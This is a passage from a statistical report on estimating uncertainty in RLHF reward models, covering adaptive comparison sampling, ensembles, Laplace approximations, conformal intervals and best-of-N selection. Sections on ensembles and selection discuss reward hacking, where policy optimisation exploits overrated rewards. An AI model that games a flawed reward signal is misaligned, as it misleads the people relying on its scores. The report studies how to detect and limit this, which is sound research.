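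The method requires selection probabilities that the developers know and that are positive for every pair in Q. Plain D-optimal selection gives its favourite pair a probability of 1 and all others 0, so no weights can recover the missing pairs. Developers can instead choose at random some of the time, but rare random choices make the estimate noisy. In the one-feature example, let Q put half its weight on each value of z. For 1,000 comparisons, the standard error depends on the share chosen at random:

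| Random choices | Probability of z = 1 | Weight on each comparison at z = 1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.038 |
| 20% | 10% | 5 | 0.040 |
| 2% | 1% | 50 | 0.099 |
| 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined |

Choosing a fifth of the pairs at random does little harm here. When only 2% are chosen at random, about ten comparisons account for half the total weight, and the normal approximation becomes doubtful.

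When responses come from a changing policy, the analyst needs the probability that each policy would have generated the pair. The ratios of these probabilities can be enormous for long texts, and a response that the earlier policies could not produce has no usable weight.

### How Chatbot Arena samples pairs

Chatbot Arena is an easier case, because the site itself chooses which two models answer. Chiang and colleagues make the probability of a pair proportional to the amount by which one more vote would shrink the standard error of its estimated win rate:

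Pₜ(a) ∝ √(Σ̂ₐ/nₐ) − √(Σ̂ₐ/(nₐ + 1)),

where nₐ is the number of votes on the pair so far and Σ̂ₐ the estimated variance of its inverse-probability-weighted votes. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come next as one with 400. The rule therefore sends votes to neglected pairs, which helps to keep the weights moderate.

The variance in this formula depends on the order in which the two models are listed. Each weighted vote is 1/Pₜ(a) if the second-listed model wins and 0 otherwise, so for a rarely sampled pair the variance is nearly proportional to that model's win rate. A pair whose second model wins 90% of the time is about three times as likely to be sampled as the same pair listed in reverse, whose second model wins 10% of the time. The inverse weights keep the target unchanged, so the order affects only efficiency.

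For valid intervals around the win rates, Chiang and colleagues require the probability of choosing each pair to stay above a positive floor and converge to a limit. Convergence plays the same role as stability, but it is hard to achieve exactly on a live leaderboard because each new model shifts the probabilities again.

To test the rule, they simulated votes from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the site's real votes. Estimating the win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with adaptive sampling and 6,800 with random sampling, or 54% more. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with adaptive sampling and 17,200 with random sampling, or 5% more. The difference is probably smaller for the scores because the rule targets each pair's own win rate, while the scores also draw on indirect comparisons through other models. The experiment measured the width of the intervals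 but did not check their coverage under adaptive sampling.

### Square-root weights

Full inverse weights hold the target fixed, but the variance of a weighted score contribution still depends on the current selection probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use the square root √(Q/πₜ) instead. Squaring this weight gives Q/πₜ, so the variance of a contribution given the past becomes

Σ_a πₜ(a) × [Q(a)/πₜ(a)] × E[sₐsₐᵀ] = Σ_a Q(a) E[sₐsₐᵀ],

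where sₐ is the unweighted score contribution of pair a. The selection probabilities have dropped out, so a normal limit no longer requires the selection rule to settle. The price is that the mean is zero only if the model is correct for every pair:

| Weight | Mean given the past if the model is wrong | Variance given the past |
|---|---|---|
| None | Changes with the selection rule | Changes with the selection rule |
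| Q/πₜ | Zero at the target for Q | Changes with the selection rule |
| √(Q/πₜ) | Changes with the selection rule | Fixed |

Neither weight deals with a wrong model and an unsettled rule at once.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitably standardised error of the square-root-weighted fit is normal in large samples, uniformly over the possible true parameters, so the result holds even with near-ties. The theorem requires selection probabilities bounded away from zero. In their simulations, they kept every probability between 5% and 95%, and the weighted logistic fit had reliable coverage where the ordinary one did not. Because the curvature can stay random, the theorem gives a joint confidence region for all the weights but no ordinary standard error for each. Projecting this region onto a single weight gives a conservative interval for that weight.

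### Intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

Earlier labels can also influence when a team stops collecting comparisons. If the team checks a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches and stops once the interval excludes zero, it will report an effect 19% of the time when there is none. The team can instead use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each comparison. With probability at least 95%, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the team can stop at any time, for any reason, and coverage will still be at least 95%.

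One construction uses the likelihood. Let Lₙ(θ) be the likelihood after n comparisons, and let L̄ₙ be its average over a distribution of θ that the analyst fixed in advance. If the model is correct, the ratio L̄ₙ/Lₙ(θ*) starts at 1, and given the past its expected next value equals its current value. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 shows that such a ratio ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The confidence sequence therefore consists of all θ with

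Lₙ(θ) > L̄ₙ/20.

It is exact in finite samples, needs no stability condition, and allows the selection rule to use past labels in any way. In the cited-sources example, with a uniform distribution over the win probability, the interval for the weight is 0.17 to 1.59. The ordinary interval, 0.42 to 1.27, is 40% narrower but valid only if the team fixed the sample size in advance.

The intervals widen as the number of features grows, because the construction covers all weights at once. With 2,048 features, about 20 units of information on each and a standard normal distribution for L̄ₙ, the multiplier that replaces 1.96 is close to 80. Zhang and colleagues tested a related bound for linear rewards and found its coverage reliable but its regions very conservative. Chiang and colleagues tried methods from the same family for detecting anomalous voters and found that they had little power. The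 likelihood construction also assumes that the preference model is correct, so it does not solve the problem of the moving target.

### Which results cover reward models

Most of the theory concerns bandits, where the algorithm observes a reward for the action it chose. *Signature Approach for Contextual Bandits with Nonlinear and Path-dependent Rewards* (Guo, He and Li, 2026) proves normality for an algorithm that usually picks the action with the highest upper confidence limit but always keeps some random exploration. The regression estimates separate weights for each action from numerical rewards, so the result does not apply to comparisons.

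Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, use adaptively chosen comparisons to rank language models whose scores depend on the prompt. They assume the Bradley–Terry model is correct. At time t, their method compares a random pair with probability 1/t^α, and otherwise compares the model that looks best for the current prompt with a random opponent. After a set time T₀, it stops exploring. They derive a normal limit from the dependent data of both stages.

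Their assumptions rule out the tie in the earlier example. Each language model must be the best for a reasonable share of prompts, and near-ties for first place must be rare. The random exploration must also last a very long time. With the value of α that they recommend when every pair of models can be compared, the T₀ in their error bound grows roughly as the eleventh power of the number of models. For ten models that is about 80 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A much shorter exploration may also be enough, but the proof gives no assurance at realistic sample sizes.

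*PILAF* (2025), a paper on how to sample responses for preference labelling, proves that a reward model's fitted parameters are asymptotically normal, even when rewards are non-linear. The theorem assumes that the reward model can express the true reward, that the estimate converges to it, and that rewards and their derivatives are bounded and smooth. These assumptions do not restrict how later pairs may depend on earlier labels, so the theorem alone does not justify a confidence interval after several adaptive rounds.

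A theorem that Zhang and colleagues wrote for bandits comes closest to covering adaptively chosen comparisons for a linear reward model. Their logistic regression is the Bradley–Terry fit if the prompt is treated as the context, the pair of responses as the action and the label as the outcome. The theorem would then apply if the model is correct, the prompts are independent draws, annotators do not carry their tastes from one comparison to the next, and the developers recorded selection probabilities that never come close to zero. It also assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the data grow, which poorly describes a reward model with thousands of features. In a survey that considers adaptive collection together with uneven prompts and differing annotators, Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that valid inference under all these complications "remains largely open".

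## Reward models built on large networks

The theory so far mostly treats the number of features as fixed while the number of comparisons grows. A reward model built on a language model may have thousands of features in its last layer and billions of weights in the layers below. Some developers freeze the network and analyse only the last layer, some add a prior on the weights, and some train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Papers call the result of each method uncertainty, but it is often not an estimate of a standard error.

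### A linear head on frozen embeddings

In the simplest design, developers keep the language model's weights fixed, remove its final layer and use the output of the remaining network, called the embedding, as the features φ(x, y). They then fit a linear head with one weight per feature. This is the linear reward model from the earlier sections, so the Fisher, sandwich and cluster-robust formulas still apply.

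The resulting variance zᵀVz covers only error in the head's weights. If two answers differ only in a date, 1648 versus 1658, the language model may give them nearly the same embedding. The feature difference is then close to zero, and so are the estimated reward difference and its standard error, even though an annotator who checks the date would strongly prefer the correct answer. The sandwich estimator cannot reveal this problem because it measures uncertainty about the best reward that these features can express. A different language model might give the two answers more distinct embeddings, but the interval does not account for the choice of model.

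Another problem arises if developers fine-tune the whole network on the comparisons and then apply the formulas to its last layer using the same comparisons. The features already fit some of the noise in the labels, so the residuals are too small. Fitting the last layer on comparisons held out from fine-tuning avoids using labels twice, but the interval still leaves out the error in the features.

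### When features are numerous

Sur and Candès (2018) show in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* that logistic regression is not safe with five or ten observations per feature, although analysts often hear that it is. They simulated 4,000 observations with 800 independent normal features and drew the outcomes from a logistic model, so the fitted model had the correct form. In this report's terms, the true reward differences had a standard deviation of 2.24, so most win probabilities lay between 1% and 99%.

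The fitted weights were on average 1.5 times too large. With so many features, some combination of weights always fits accidental patterns in the labels, and fitting them pushes the fitted probabilities towards 0 and 1. A true win probability of 90% is estimated as about 96% if the reward difference is 1.5 times too large.

The estimates also varied far more than the textbook formula predicts. For a weight whose true value was zero, the Fisher information at the true weights gives a standard error of 2.66, but the estimates' standard deviation was 4.75. Software reports a standard error between these two values because it uses the fitted probabilities, which are overconfident. This makes p̂(1 − p̂) smaller and the standard error larger. Even so, the reported standard error for one such weight never reached 4.5 in 10,000 simulated datasets. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level rejected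 the true value of zero 10.8% of the time.

Sur and Candès derive equations that predict these distortions from the number of features per comparison and the spread of the true reward differences. The first two rows below use their solutions, and the last interpolates between them. The coverage column follows from the same theory, for a nominal 95% interval around a reward difference of 2.24:

| Features per comparison | Weights too large by a factor of | Standard error from the true Fisher information | Actual standard deviation | Coverage for the reward difference |
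|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.50 | 2.66 | 4.74 | 84% |
| 0.10 | 1.17 | 2.66 | 3.35 | 91% |
| 0.06 | about 1.09 | 2.66 | about 3.0 | about 93% |

The last row corresponds to the PRISM fit by Liu, Lu and Sun, who trained a head with 2,048 features on 80% of their 42,306 comparisons, or about 34,000. The distortion is noticeable but modest, and would be smaller if the true reward differences varied less than in the simulation. Dependence between comparisons matters more in this dataset. A correlation of 0.1 among one annotator's comparisons would nearly double the standard errors. Pairs from the same prompt also overlap. Four responses give six pairs but only three linearly independent feature differences, so the 34,000 comparisons contain less information than the 0.06 ratio of features to comparisons suggests.

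With still more features, no finite fit exists, because some set of weights predicts every label correctly. If the features are unrelated to the labels, this happens once there is more than one feature for every two comparisons. For reward differences as spread out as in the simulation, the limit is about one feature for every three comparisons, according to the formula that Sur and Candès use. A head with 4,096 features would then need more than about 12,600 comparisons for a finite fit.

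Sur and Candès use this limit to correct the fit. An analyst draws smaller and smaller subsets of the data until some set of weights predicts every label in the subset. The analyst uses the size at which this happens to estimate how widely the true reward differences vary, then solves the equations for the factors by which to shrink the weights and widen the intervals. The theory assumes independent normal features but extends to correlated ones, because an unpenalised logistic fit gives the same probabilities after any invertible linear change of the features. Sur and Candès also found it accurate for simulated genetic data with features that take only three values. Embeddings may have heavier tails than either kind of feature. Developers also usually add a penalty or stop training early, and the equations cover neither practice.

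### The bootstrap in high dimension

Resampling does not solve the problem. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) found that two common versions of the bootstrap fail in opposite directions in linear regression. The residual bootstrap keeps the features, draws errors from the fitted residuals and adds them to the fitted values. Its confidence intervals missed the true coefficient much more often than the nominal rate. Overfitting makes the residuals smaller than the true errors, so the simulated datasets contain too little noise.

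The pairs bootstrap resamples whole observations, as does the algorithm for comparisons in the section on bootstrap intervals. Its intervals were too wide to be useful. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct observations but the same number of features, so each refit is a harder estimation problem than the original fit. El Karoui and Purdom propose another resampling scheme that helps somewhat, but using it requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

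With preference labels, the pairs bootstrap can fail even when the original fit is finite. A fit is not finite if some set of weights predicts every label. Repeated comparisons don't affect whether such weights exist, and a resample has fewer distinct comparisons than the original data. For the head with 4,096 features, 12,600 comparisons are enough for a finite fit, but the dataset would need about 20,000 for its resamples to have finite fits too. In the PRISM example, a resample has about 0.10 features per distinct comparison instead of 0.06, so the refitted weights are more inflated and more variable than the originals.

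When only the head is fitted and the embeddings are frozen, checking interval coverage by simulation takes little compute. An analyst can keep the real embeddings, choose a plausible θ, and then simulate new labels from it and refit the head a thousand times. Liu, Lu and Sun simulated coverage with three reward features, so their results cannot show how the intervals perform with 2,048 features.

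### The last-layer Laplace approximation

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution for the weights and updates it with the comparisons. The usual prior for a linear head is normal, with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. The exact posterior has no simple form under the logistic likelihood, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak. Its variance matrix is the inverse of

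H = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is the Fisher information from the comparisons, and λI is the information the prior adds. The uncertainty score for a single response is φᵀH⁻¹φ, and the variance of a reward difference is zᵀH⁻¹z. As λ approaches zero, the latter becomes the model-based variance zᵀVz, provided the data cover every direction. It inherits the assumptions that the comparisons are independent and the preference model is correct.

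The prior matters most where data are scarce. In the cited-sources example, the comparisons supply 21 units of information about the weight on sources, so the weight's standard deviation is 0.21 with λ = 1, close to the 0.22 without a prior. If no comparison involves a table, the standard deviation of the weight on tables is 1/√λ, which is 1 for λ = 1 and 10 for λ = 0.01. This value depends entirely on the analyst's choice of λ. It can still be used to flag an unfamiliar response, but it does not measure how wrong the reward is likely to be.

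The choice of λ also depends on the scale of the features. If a typical feature difference has length 10, a prior with λ = 1 gives reward differences a standard deviation of 10, which puts most win probabilities close to 0 or 1. An analyst who expects reward differences of about 2 would set λ to 25.

*RewardUQ* includes a Laplace head, simplified as in earlier work on active learning. It drops the weights p̂(1 − p̂) from H so that developers can add each new comparison to the matrix without recomputing the rest. Since p̂(1 − p̂) is at most a quarter, dropping the weights makes the data appear at least four times as informative as they are. In the cited-sources example, the standard error of the weight falls from 0.22 to 0.10. The study then multiplies the standard deviation by 0.5 to form its bounds, which here run from 0.80 to 0.90. If the model is correct, such an interval covers the true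 weight only about 18% of the time.

With real embeddings, the error can also go the other way and make the bounds too wide, because the study computes them separately for each response. This counts uncertainty about shared features that would cancel in the reward difference. The two errors may not offset each other, so the bounds have no known confidence level.

The printed equations also use different priors for the fit and the uncertainty. The fit adds the penalty λ to the average loss over comparisons, whereas H adds the same λ to a sum over comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons, the prior is 62,000 times as strong in the fit as in H. The fitted weights therefore stay near zero in directions that the data barely cover, while the stated uncertainty in those directions is very large.

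### Laplace approximations for fine-tuned weights

If developers fine-tune the whole network, φ changes with the weights and the reward is no longer linear in the weights. Near the fitted weights, however, it is approximately linear, and the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights replaces φ. The formula for H still applies, with differences between gradients instead of feature differences, but H would have a billion rows for a network with a billion weights.

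Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of trainable weights by freezing each large weight matrix and training a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* cites *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) as applying the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights.

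A whole network still has millions of adapter weights, so H itself needs an approximation. One option keeps only the k directions in weight space about which the comparisons are most informative. If direction j has unit vector uⱼ and information dⱼ, the variance for a gradient difference g becomes

(1/λ) × [‖g‖² − Σⱼ dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ) × (uⱼᵀg)²].

The first term is the prior variance, and each retained direction subtracts the amount by which the data reduce the variance along it. The omitted directions keep their prior variance, so this approximation overstates the variance given by the full Laplace formula. The result still omits uncertainty about the frozen weights and about other solutions that training might have reached from a different starting point.

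### How an ensemble produces an uncertainty estimate

Most work on uncertainty in reward models uses ensembles:

1. Train K reward models that differ in some respect.
2. Compute the reward difference dₖ = rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, y′) for each member k.
3. Report the mean d̄ of the K values as the estimate.
4. Report their standard deviation, √(Σₖ (dₖ − d̄)²/(K − 1)), as the uncertainty.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the arbitrary constant that each member can add to all its scores for a prompt. Many implementations skip this step and take the standard deviation of the members' scores for a single response. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) describes ten reward models, trained on the same data with the same settings, that give widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. We cannot tell from scores for a single response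 how much of that spread is disagreement about quality and how much is a difference in constants. Comparing each model's score for this answer with its score for a second answer to the same prompt would separate the two.

*RewardUQ* instead uses the centring penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues, which only reduces the differences in constants, whereas subtraction removes them completely.

The standard deviation across a small ensemble is a noisy estimate of the true spread. If the members' reward differences are normally distributed, the standard deviation from five members will fall between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value in 95% of cases. With 20 members, the range is still about 0.7 to 1.3.

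### Why the spread is not a standard error in general

A standard error describes how much the estimate would change with new comparisons. Ensemble members that differ only by random seed are trained on the same comparisons, so their spread leaves this variation out. With a linear head, the loss has a single minimum, so every seed reaches the same weights if training converges. In the cited-sources example, every member would return 0.85 and the spread would be zero, although the standard error is 0.22. In a deep network, different seeds lead to different solutions, and the spread measures how much the result depends on the initial weights and the order of the data.

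If each ensemble member trains on its own bootstrap sample, the spread across members reflects variation in the comparisons. This spread estimates the sandwich standard error when the model is a converged linear head with few features. No comparable general result exists for fine-tuned networks, because training often stops after one pass through the data and the members also differ by seed.

The source of the spread also determines whether averaging reduces the error. If members differ only through independent seed noise, averaging 20 of them makes the standard deviation from that noise 4.5 times smaller. Averaging bootstrap members does not reduce sampling error in this way, because they all draw on one original dataset. Dividing the spread of K members by √K is therefore correct for seed noise but would badly understate sampling error.

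Ensemble members can also start from different pretraining runs, which varies the embedding that the frozen-head approach holds fixed. Afrin and Shihab report that Eisenstein and colleagues found diversity introduced before fine-tuning more useful than diversity introduced only during it. But separate pretraining runs are expensive, and their training texts usually overlap.

In Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a simple decomposition shows what disagreement can measure. Write the error of member k as c + uₖ, where c is an error that all members share and the uₖ are independent of c and of one another. Then

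variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K,
expected squared spread = Var(u).

The second line does not include the shared error. For example, an ensemble of five models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1 has a typical spread of 0.32 and a typical error of 1.01. Another ensemble of five with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1 has a spread of 1 and an error of 0.45. The first ensemble appears three times as certain, but its error is more than twice as large.

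Adding more members would not help, because the scores contain no information about c. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function h to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error. The scores stay the same, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two cases. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as new human labels, that does not contain the same error. If annotators overvalue confident answers, for example, new labels from the same people will repeat that error.

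### Early evidence from Gleave and Irving

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of language reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), training the members on bootstrap samples. They used the ensemble's uncertainty to decide which comparisons to label next. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, this did no better than choosing comparisons at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's error. Both results would be expected if all members shared most of the error.

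A weak correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because even perfect standard errors predict the size of individual errors poorly. If errors are normal, with exactly known standard deviations that vary by 30% around their mean, the correlation between the standard deviations and the sizes of the errors is only 0.36. It is lower still if researchers judge errors against single noisy labels. The failure in active learning is therefore more informative, although it concerns the spread's usefulness for choosing comparisons, and neither result measures coverage.

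### RewardUQ: a systematic comparison

*RewardUQ*, from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four methods under one procedure:

| Method | Trained parts | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on frozen embeddings | Simplified Laplace approximation |
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on frozen embeddings | Standard deviation of 20 scores |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own head | Standard deviation of 8 scores |
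| Dropout | One policy, trained with DPO | Standard deviation over 20 random masks |

Dropout randomly sets some of the activations before the last layer to zero. The resulting spread depends on the dropout rate, which the developers choose, and does not necessarily shrink with more comparisons. If a linear head has a weight of 0.85 on citing a source, a dropout rate of 5% gives a standard deviation of 0.19 whether the weight came from 100 comparisons or a million. The standard error of the weight would fall from 0.22 to 0.002 with the same increase in comparisons.

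The researchers started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensemble and the dropout method needed more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They tuned every method on UltraFeedback, repeated the training on two other datasets, and tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning.

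Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two rewards do not overlap. The study combines these in a ranking score. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which CT and CF are confident,

ranking score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

For example, 80 correct predictions with 40 confident ones, and 20 incorrect predictions with 2 confident ones, give 0.42.

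The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. With ordinary Qwen 3 models, both frozen-embedding methods did worse than the two methods that fine-tune the network, but they improved greatly when they started from Skywork models. Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

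However, the ranking score depends heavily on accuracy. A reward model that reported zero uncertainty, and so was confident about every prediction, would score 0.40 with 80% accuracy, almost as much as the example above, and 0.62 with 90% accuracy. A better starting model can therefore raise the score without improving the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* finds that the Skywork models raised both accuracy and the share of predictions that were confident and correct, so the results do not show whether the uncertainty estimates themselves improved.

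The Skywork result also shows that uncertainty estimates for frozen embeddings are incomplete. They account only for the comparisons used to fit the head, at most 273,000, and omit any error that the 26 million earlier comparisons left in the embedding.

### Calibration of bounds and coverage

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration. It computes the expected calibration error by grouping comparisons by predicted win probability and averaging the gaps between the predicted and observed win rates. It computes a similar error for bounds by grouping comparisons by predicted lower bound and counting only the amount by which the average bound exceeds the observed win rate. Upper bounds give the same result, because swapping the two responses turns an upper bound into a lower bound. In the detailed results for two Qwen 3 models, the calibration error was below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.01. Across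 all settings, the bound error typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the head ensemble on the largest Qwen 3 model.

A low bound error is easy to achieve. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every win probability would have a bound error of zero but would be useless. A method that reports no uncertainty, with intervals of zero width, has a bound error equal to half its calibration error. The researchers chose settings with a bound error of at most 0.01, a limit that any model with a calibration error of 0.02 would meet with zero-width intervals.

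Averaging within groups also hides individual failures. Suppose every comparison in a group has a lower bound of 60%, and the true win probability is 90% for half of them and 40% for the rest. The average is 65%, so the bound error is zero, but half the intervals don't contain the true probability.

Measuring coverage requires the true win probability of each pair, which a benchmark with one label per comparison does not provide. Researchers could collect 100 votes on each of a few hundred pairs, which would estimate each win probability with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Alternatively, they could treat one fitted reward model as the truth, simulate labels from it and retrain. Repeating this 100 times with an ensemble of eight models would take 800 training runs. *RewardUQ* does neither, so its results do not show how often the bounds from any of the four methods contain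 the true value.

### Heads that predict a variance

Some reward models have a second output, a variance s² for each response. The reward is then a random draw from a normal distribution with mean r and variance s², and the win probability is an average over the draws for both responses. For a reward difference Δ and variances s² and s′², it is approximately

σ(Δ / √(1 + π(s² + s′²)/8)), with π ≈ 3.14.

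If some people love a joke and others find it offensive, a large predicted variance can represent their disagreement, which is label noise. *RewardUQ* leaves variance heads out of its comparison because its model attributes all label noise to the Bernoulli draw in the Bradley–Terry formula. A small predicted variance is not evidence that the reward model was trained on enough comparisons, because on an unfamiliar prompt the variance is an extrapolation, just like the reward.

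Comparisons may not determine the variance. A win rate of 73% fits a reward difference of 1 with no variance as well as it fits a reward difference of 2 with a variance of 3.8 for each response. More votes on the same pair would measure the win rate more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing more responses to the same prompt can help separate the variances from the rewards. With m responses, there are m − 1 reward differences and m variances to estimate, from at most m(m − 1)/2 win probabilities. Four responses give 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9. The separation therefore requires at least five responses, with enough votes on every pair to estimate its win rate. Most preference datasets have one label per comparison and use each response only once. A variance head trained on them must rely on patterns across prompts, so the result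 depends on how the network shares information between responses.

Absolute ratings provide the missing information, because several ratings of one response show their spread directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network on numerical scores instead of comparisons. The network predicts several quantiles of the score for each response, and they use the median as the reward. They then use conformal prediction to turn the quantiles into an interval. On a held-out calibration set, they find how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles an interval must include to contain, say, 90% of the observed scores, and use that number for new responses.

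This procedure guarantees coverage, unlike the Laplace and ensemble methods. If new responses come from the same population as the calibration set, the interval contains the score with at least the stated probability, even if the network predicts poorly. The guarantee holds on average over responses. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage becomes correct for almost every kind of response in large samples, but only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and each score distribution has a single peak.

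The interval covers the next observed score, not the average score that people would give. If scores for a response are normal with a standard deviation of 2, a 90% interval extends about 3.3 points on either side of the mean even with unlimited training data. Its width therefore reflects both disagreement among raters and error in the network, and a reader cannot tell from one wide interval which of them caused it. The guarantee also stops holding during policy training, because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the calibration set.

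## Using reward uncertainty to choose responses and train policies

A standard error describes the error in the estimated reward of a response chosen in advance. Best-of-n sampling and policy training instead select responses for their high estimated rewards, which favours responses whose rewards the model overestimates.

### The selection effect

Suppose N responses to a prompt have the same true reward r, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard error s. The estimate for response k is r + s·eₖ, where eₖ is a standard normal variable, so the highest estimate is r + s·max eₖ. The probability that max eₖ is below t is Φ(t)^N, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, because all N values of eₖ must be below t. For N = 10, the mean of max eₖ is 1.54, so the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true reward that all ten responses share.

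The usual 95% interval around the winner's estimate contains r only if the maximum lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The probability of this is 0.975^N − 0.025^N, which falls quickly as N grows:

| Responses | Winner's expected error, in standard errors | Coverage of the usual interval for the winner | Multiplier for simultaneous 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 95% | 2.24 |
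| 10 | 1.54 | 78% | 2.80 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 4% | 3.54 |

The usual 95% interval is pointwise: it covers the reward of one response, fixed in advance, in 95% of samples. Simultaneous intervals cover the rewards of all N responses at once in 95% of samples, so they also cover the reward of whichever response is chosen. Their multiplier on the standard error grows slowly with N. Policy training, however, searches over every response the policy can write, and covering all of those requires a multiplier of about 46 for a reward model with 2,048 features.

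Afrin and Shihab prove a bound that does not require independent errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the response the reward model scores highest among N has an expected error of at most s√(2 log N), which is 2.1s for ten responses and 3.1s for 128. On average, that response's true reward is below the highest true reward among the N by at most twice this bound.

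Responses usually differ in quality, so part of the highest-scoring response's lead is real. If true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten responses has an estimated reward 2.18 above the average. Half of that lead is error, so selecting this response still improves the true reward, but by about 1.09.

A linear reward model scores all the candidates with the same weights, so their errors are correlated. Error that they share does not affect which one wins, so a correlation of ρ multiplies the winner's expected error by √(1 − ρ). But the weights are also shared across prompts, so the mistakes do not average out. If the weight on citing a source is 0.2 too high, selection favours responses with sources on every prompt.

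### Lower-confidence-bound selection

One cautious rule is to choose the response with the highest r̂ − λs, where r̂ is the response's estimated reward, s is its standard error and λ sets the degree of caution. With λ = 1.96, this score is the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. The penalty can change the choice only if the standard errors differ, because equal standard errors lower every score by the same amount.

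Suppose every interval r̂ ± λs contains its response's true reward. The chosen response's true reward is then at least its lower bound. Because the rule picks the highest lower bound, that bound is at least as high as the lower bound of the best response, the one with the highest true reward. The best response's lower bound is at most 2λs* below its true reward, where s* is its standard error. The chosen response's true reward is therefore at most 2λs* below the best response's. This guarantee doesn't depend on the standard errors of the other responses, whereas a rule that uses r̂ alone may pick a poor response with a huge standard error.

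The argument holds only if the intervals are simultaneous. Liu, Lu and Sun derive the rule from an ellipsoid of plausible weights, and the resulting score has the same form as the lower end of their pointwise interval. They write the multiplier in both formulas as a normal quantile for some α, but in the ellipsoid α depends on the number of features, so a rule that uses 1.96 does not have the guarantee.

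Their bound on the average loss has another problem. It averages the feature vectors of the best responses over prompts before computing a standard error. If those vectors cancelled, the bound would be zero even though the rule could still make mistakes. The argument above supports only a larger bound, the average of the standard errors computed separately for each prompt.

The choice also depends on how the analyst anchors the rewards. If two responses have estimates of 1.0 and 0.7 and standard errors of 0.5 and 0.1, their scores with λ = 1 are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second wins. Adding an error with variance 4 that affects both rewards equally, as an uncertain prompt-only feature would, raises the standard errors to 2.06 and 2.00. The scores become −1.06 and −1.30, and the first response wins, even though the added error is irrelevant to which response is better. Measuring each reward as a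 difference from a fixed reference response to the same prompt removes this error.

### A best-of-N experiment

Liu, Lu and Sun tested the rule with the reward model that they had fitted to PRISM. For each of 805 prompts, they generated 128 responses with mistral-7b-sft-beta, an open language model. They selected one response by its estimated reward or by its lower bound, and scored the selected responses with another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. They repeated this with three existing variants of best-of-N, which add a term for the response's length or for its distance from the policy's usual output. These are the average scores for plain selection and for the variant with a KL penalty:

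| Candidates | Plain, estimate | Plain, lower bound | KL penalty, estimate | KL penalty, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 232.7 | 237.5 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 246.5 | 246.8 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 214.0 | 212.8 |

The lower bound did better in 17 of the 20 combinations of variant and number of candidates. This is weaker evidence than 17 wins in 20 independent comparisons would be, because all 20 use the same prompts and reward model. Liu, Lu and Sun also give no standard errors for the differences.

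The gains are also small compared with the other differences in the experiment. Going from 40 to 128 candidates lowered the score of plain selection by 50 points, which suggests that plain selection picked overrated responses more often when it had more candidates. The lower bound recovered about 5 of those points. A penalty on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a response lies from the policy's typical output, raised the score at 128 candidates by 98 points without using standard errors.

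The anchor may explain why using the lower bound changed so little. Liu, Lu and Sun's two printed intervals have nearly equal widths, which suggests that error common to all answers makes up most of the standard errors. If so, the penalty is almost the same for every candidate and rarely changes which one is chosen. Two intervals are not enough to settle this, but the share of prompts on which the two rules chose different responses would be.

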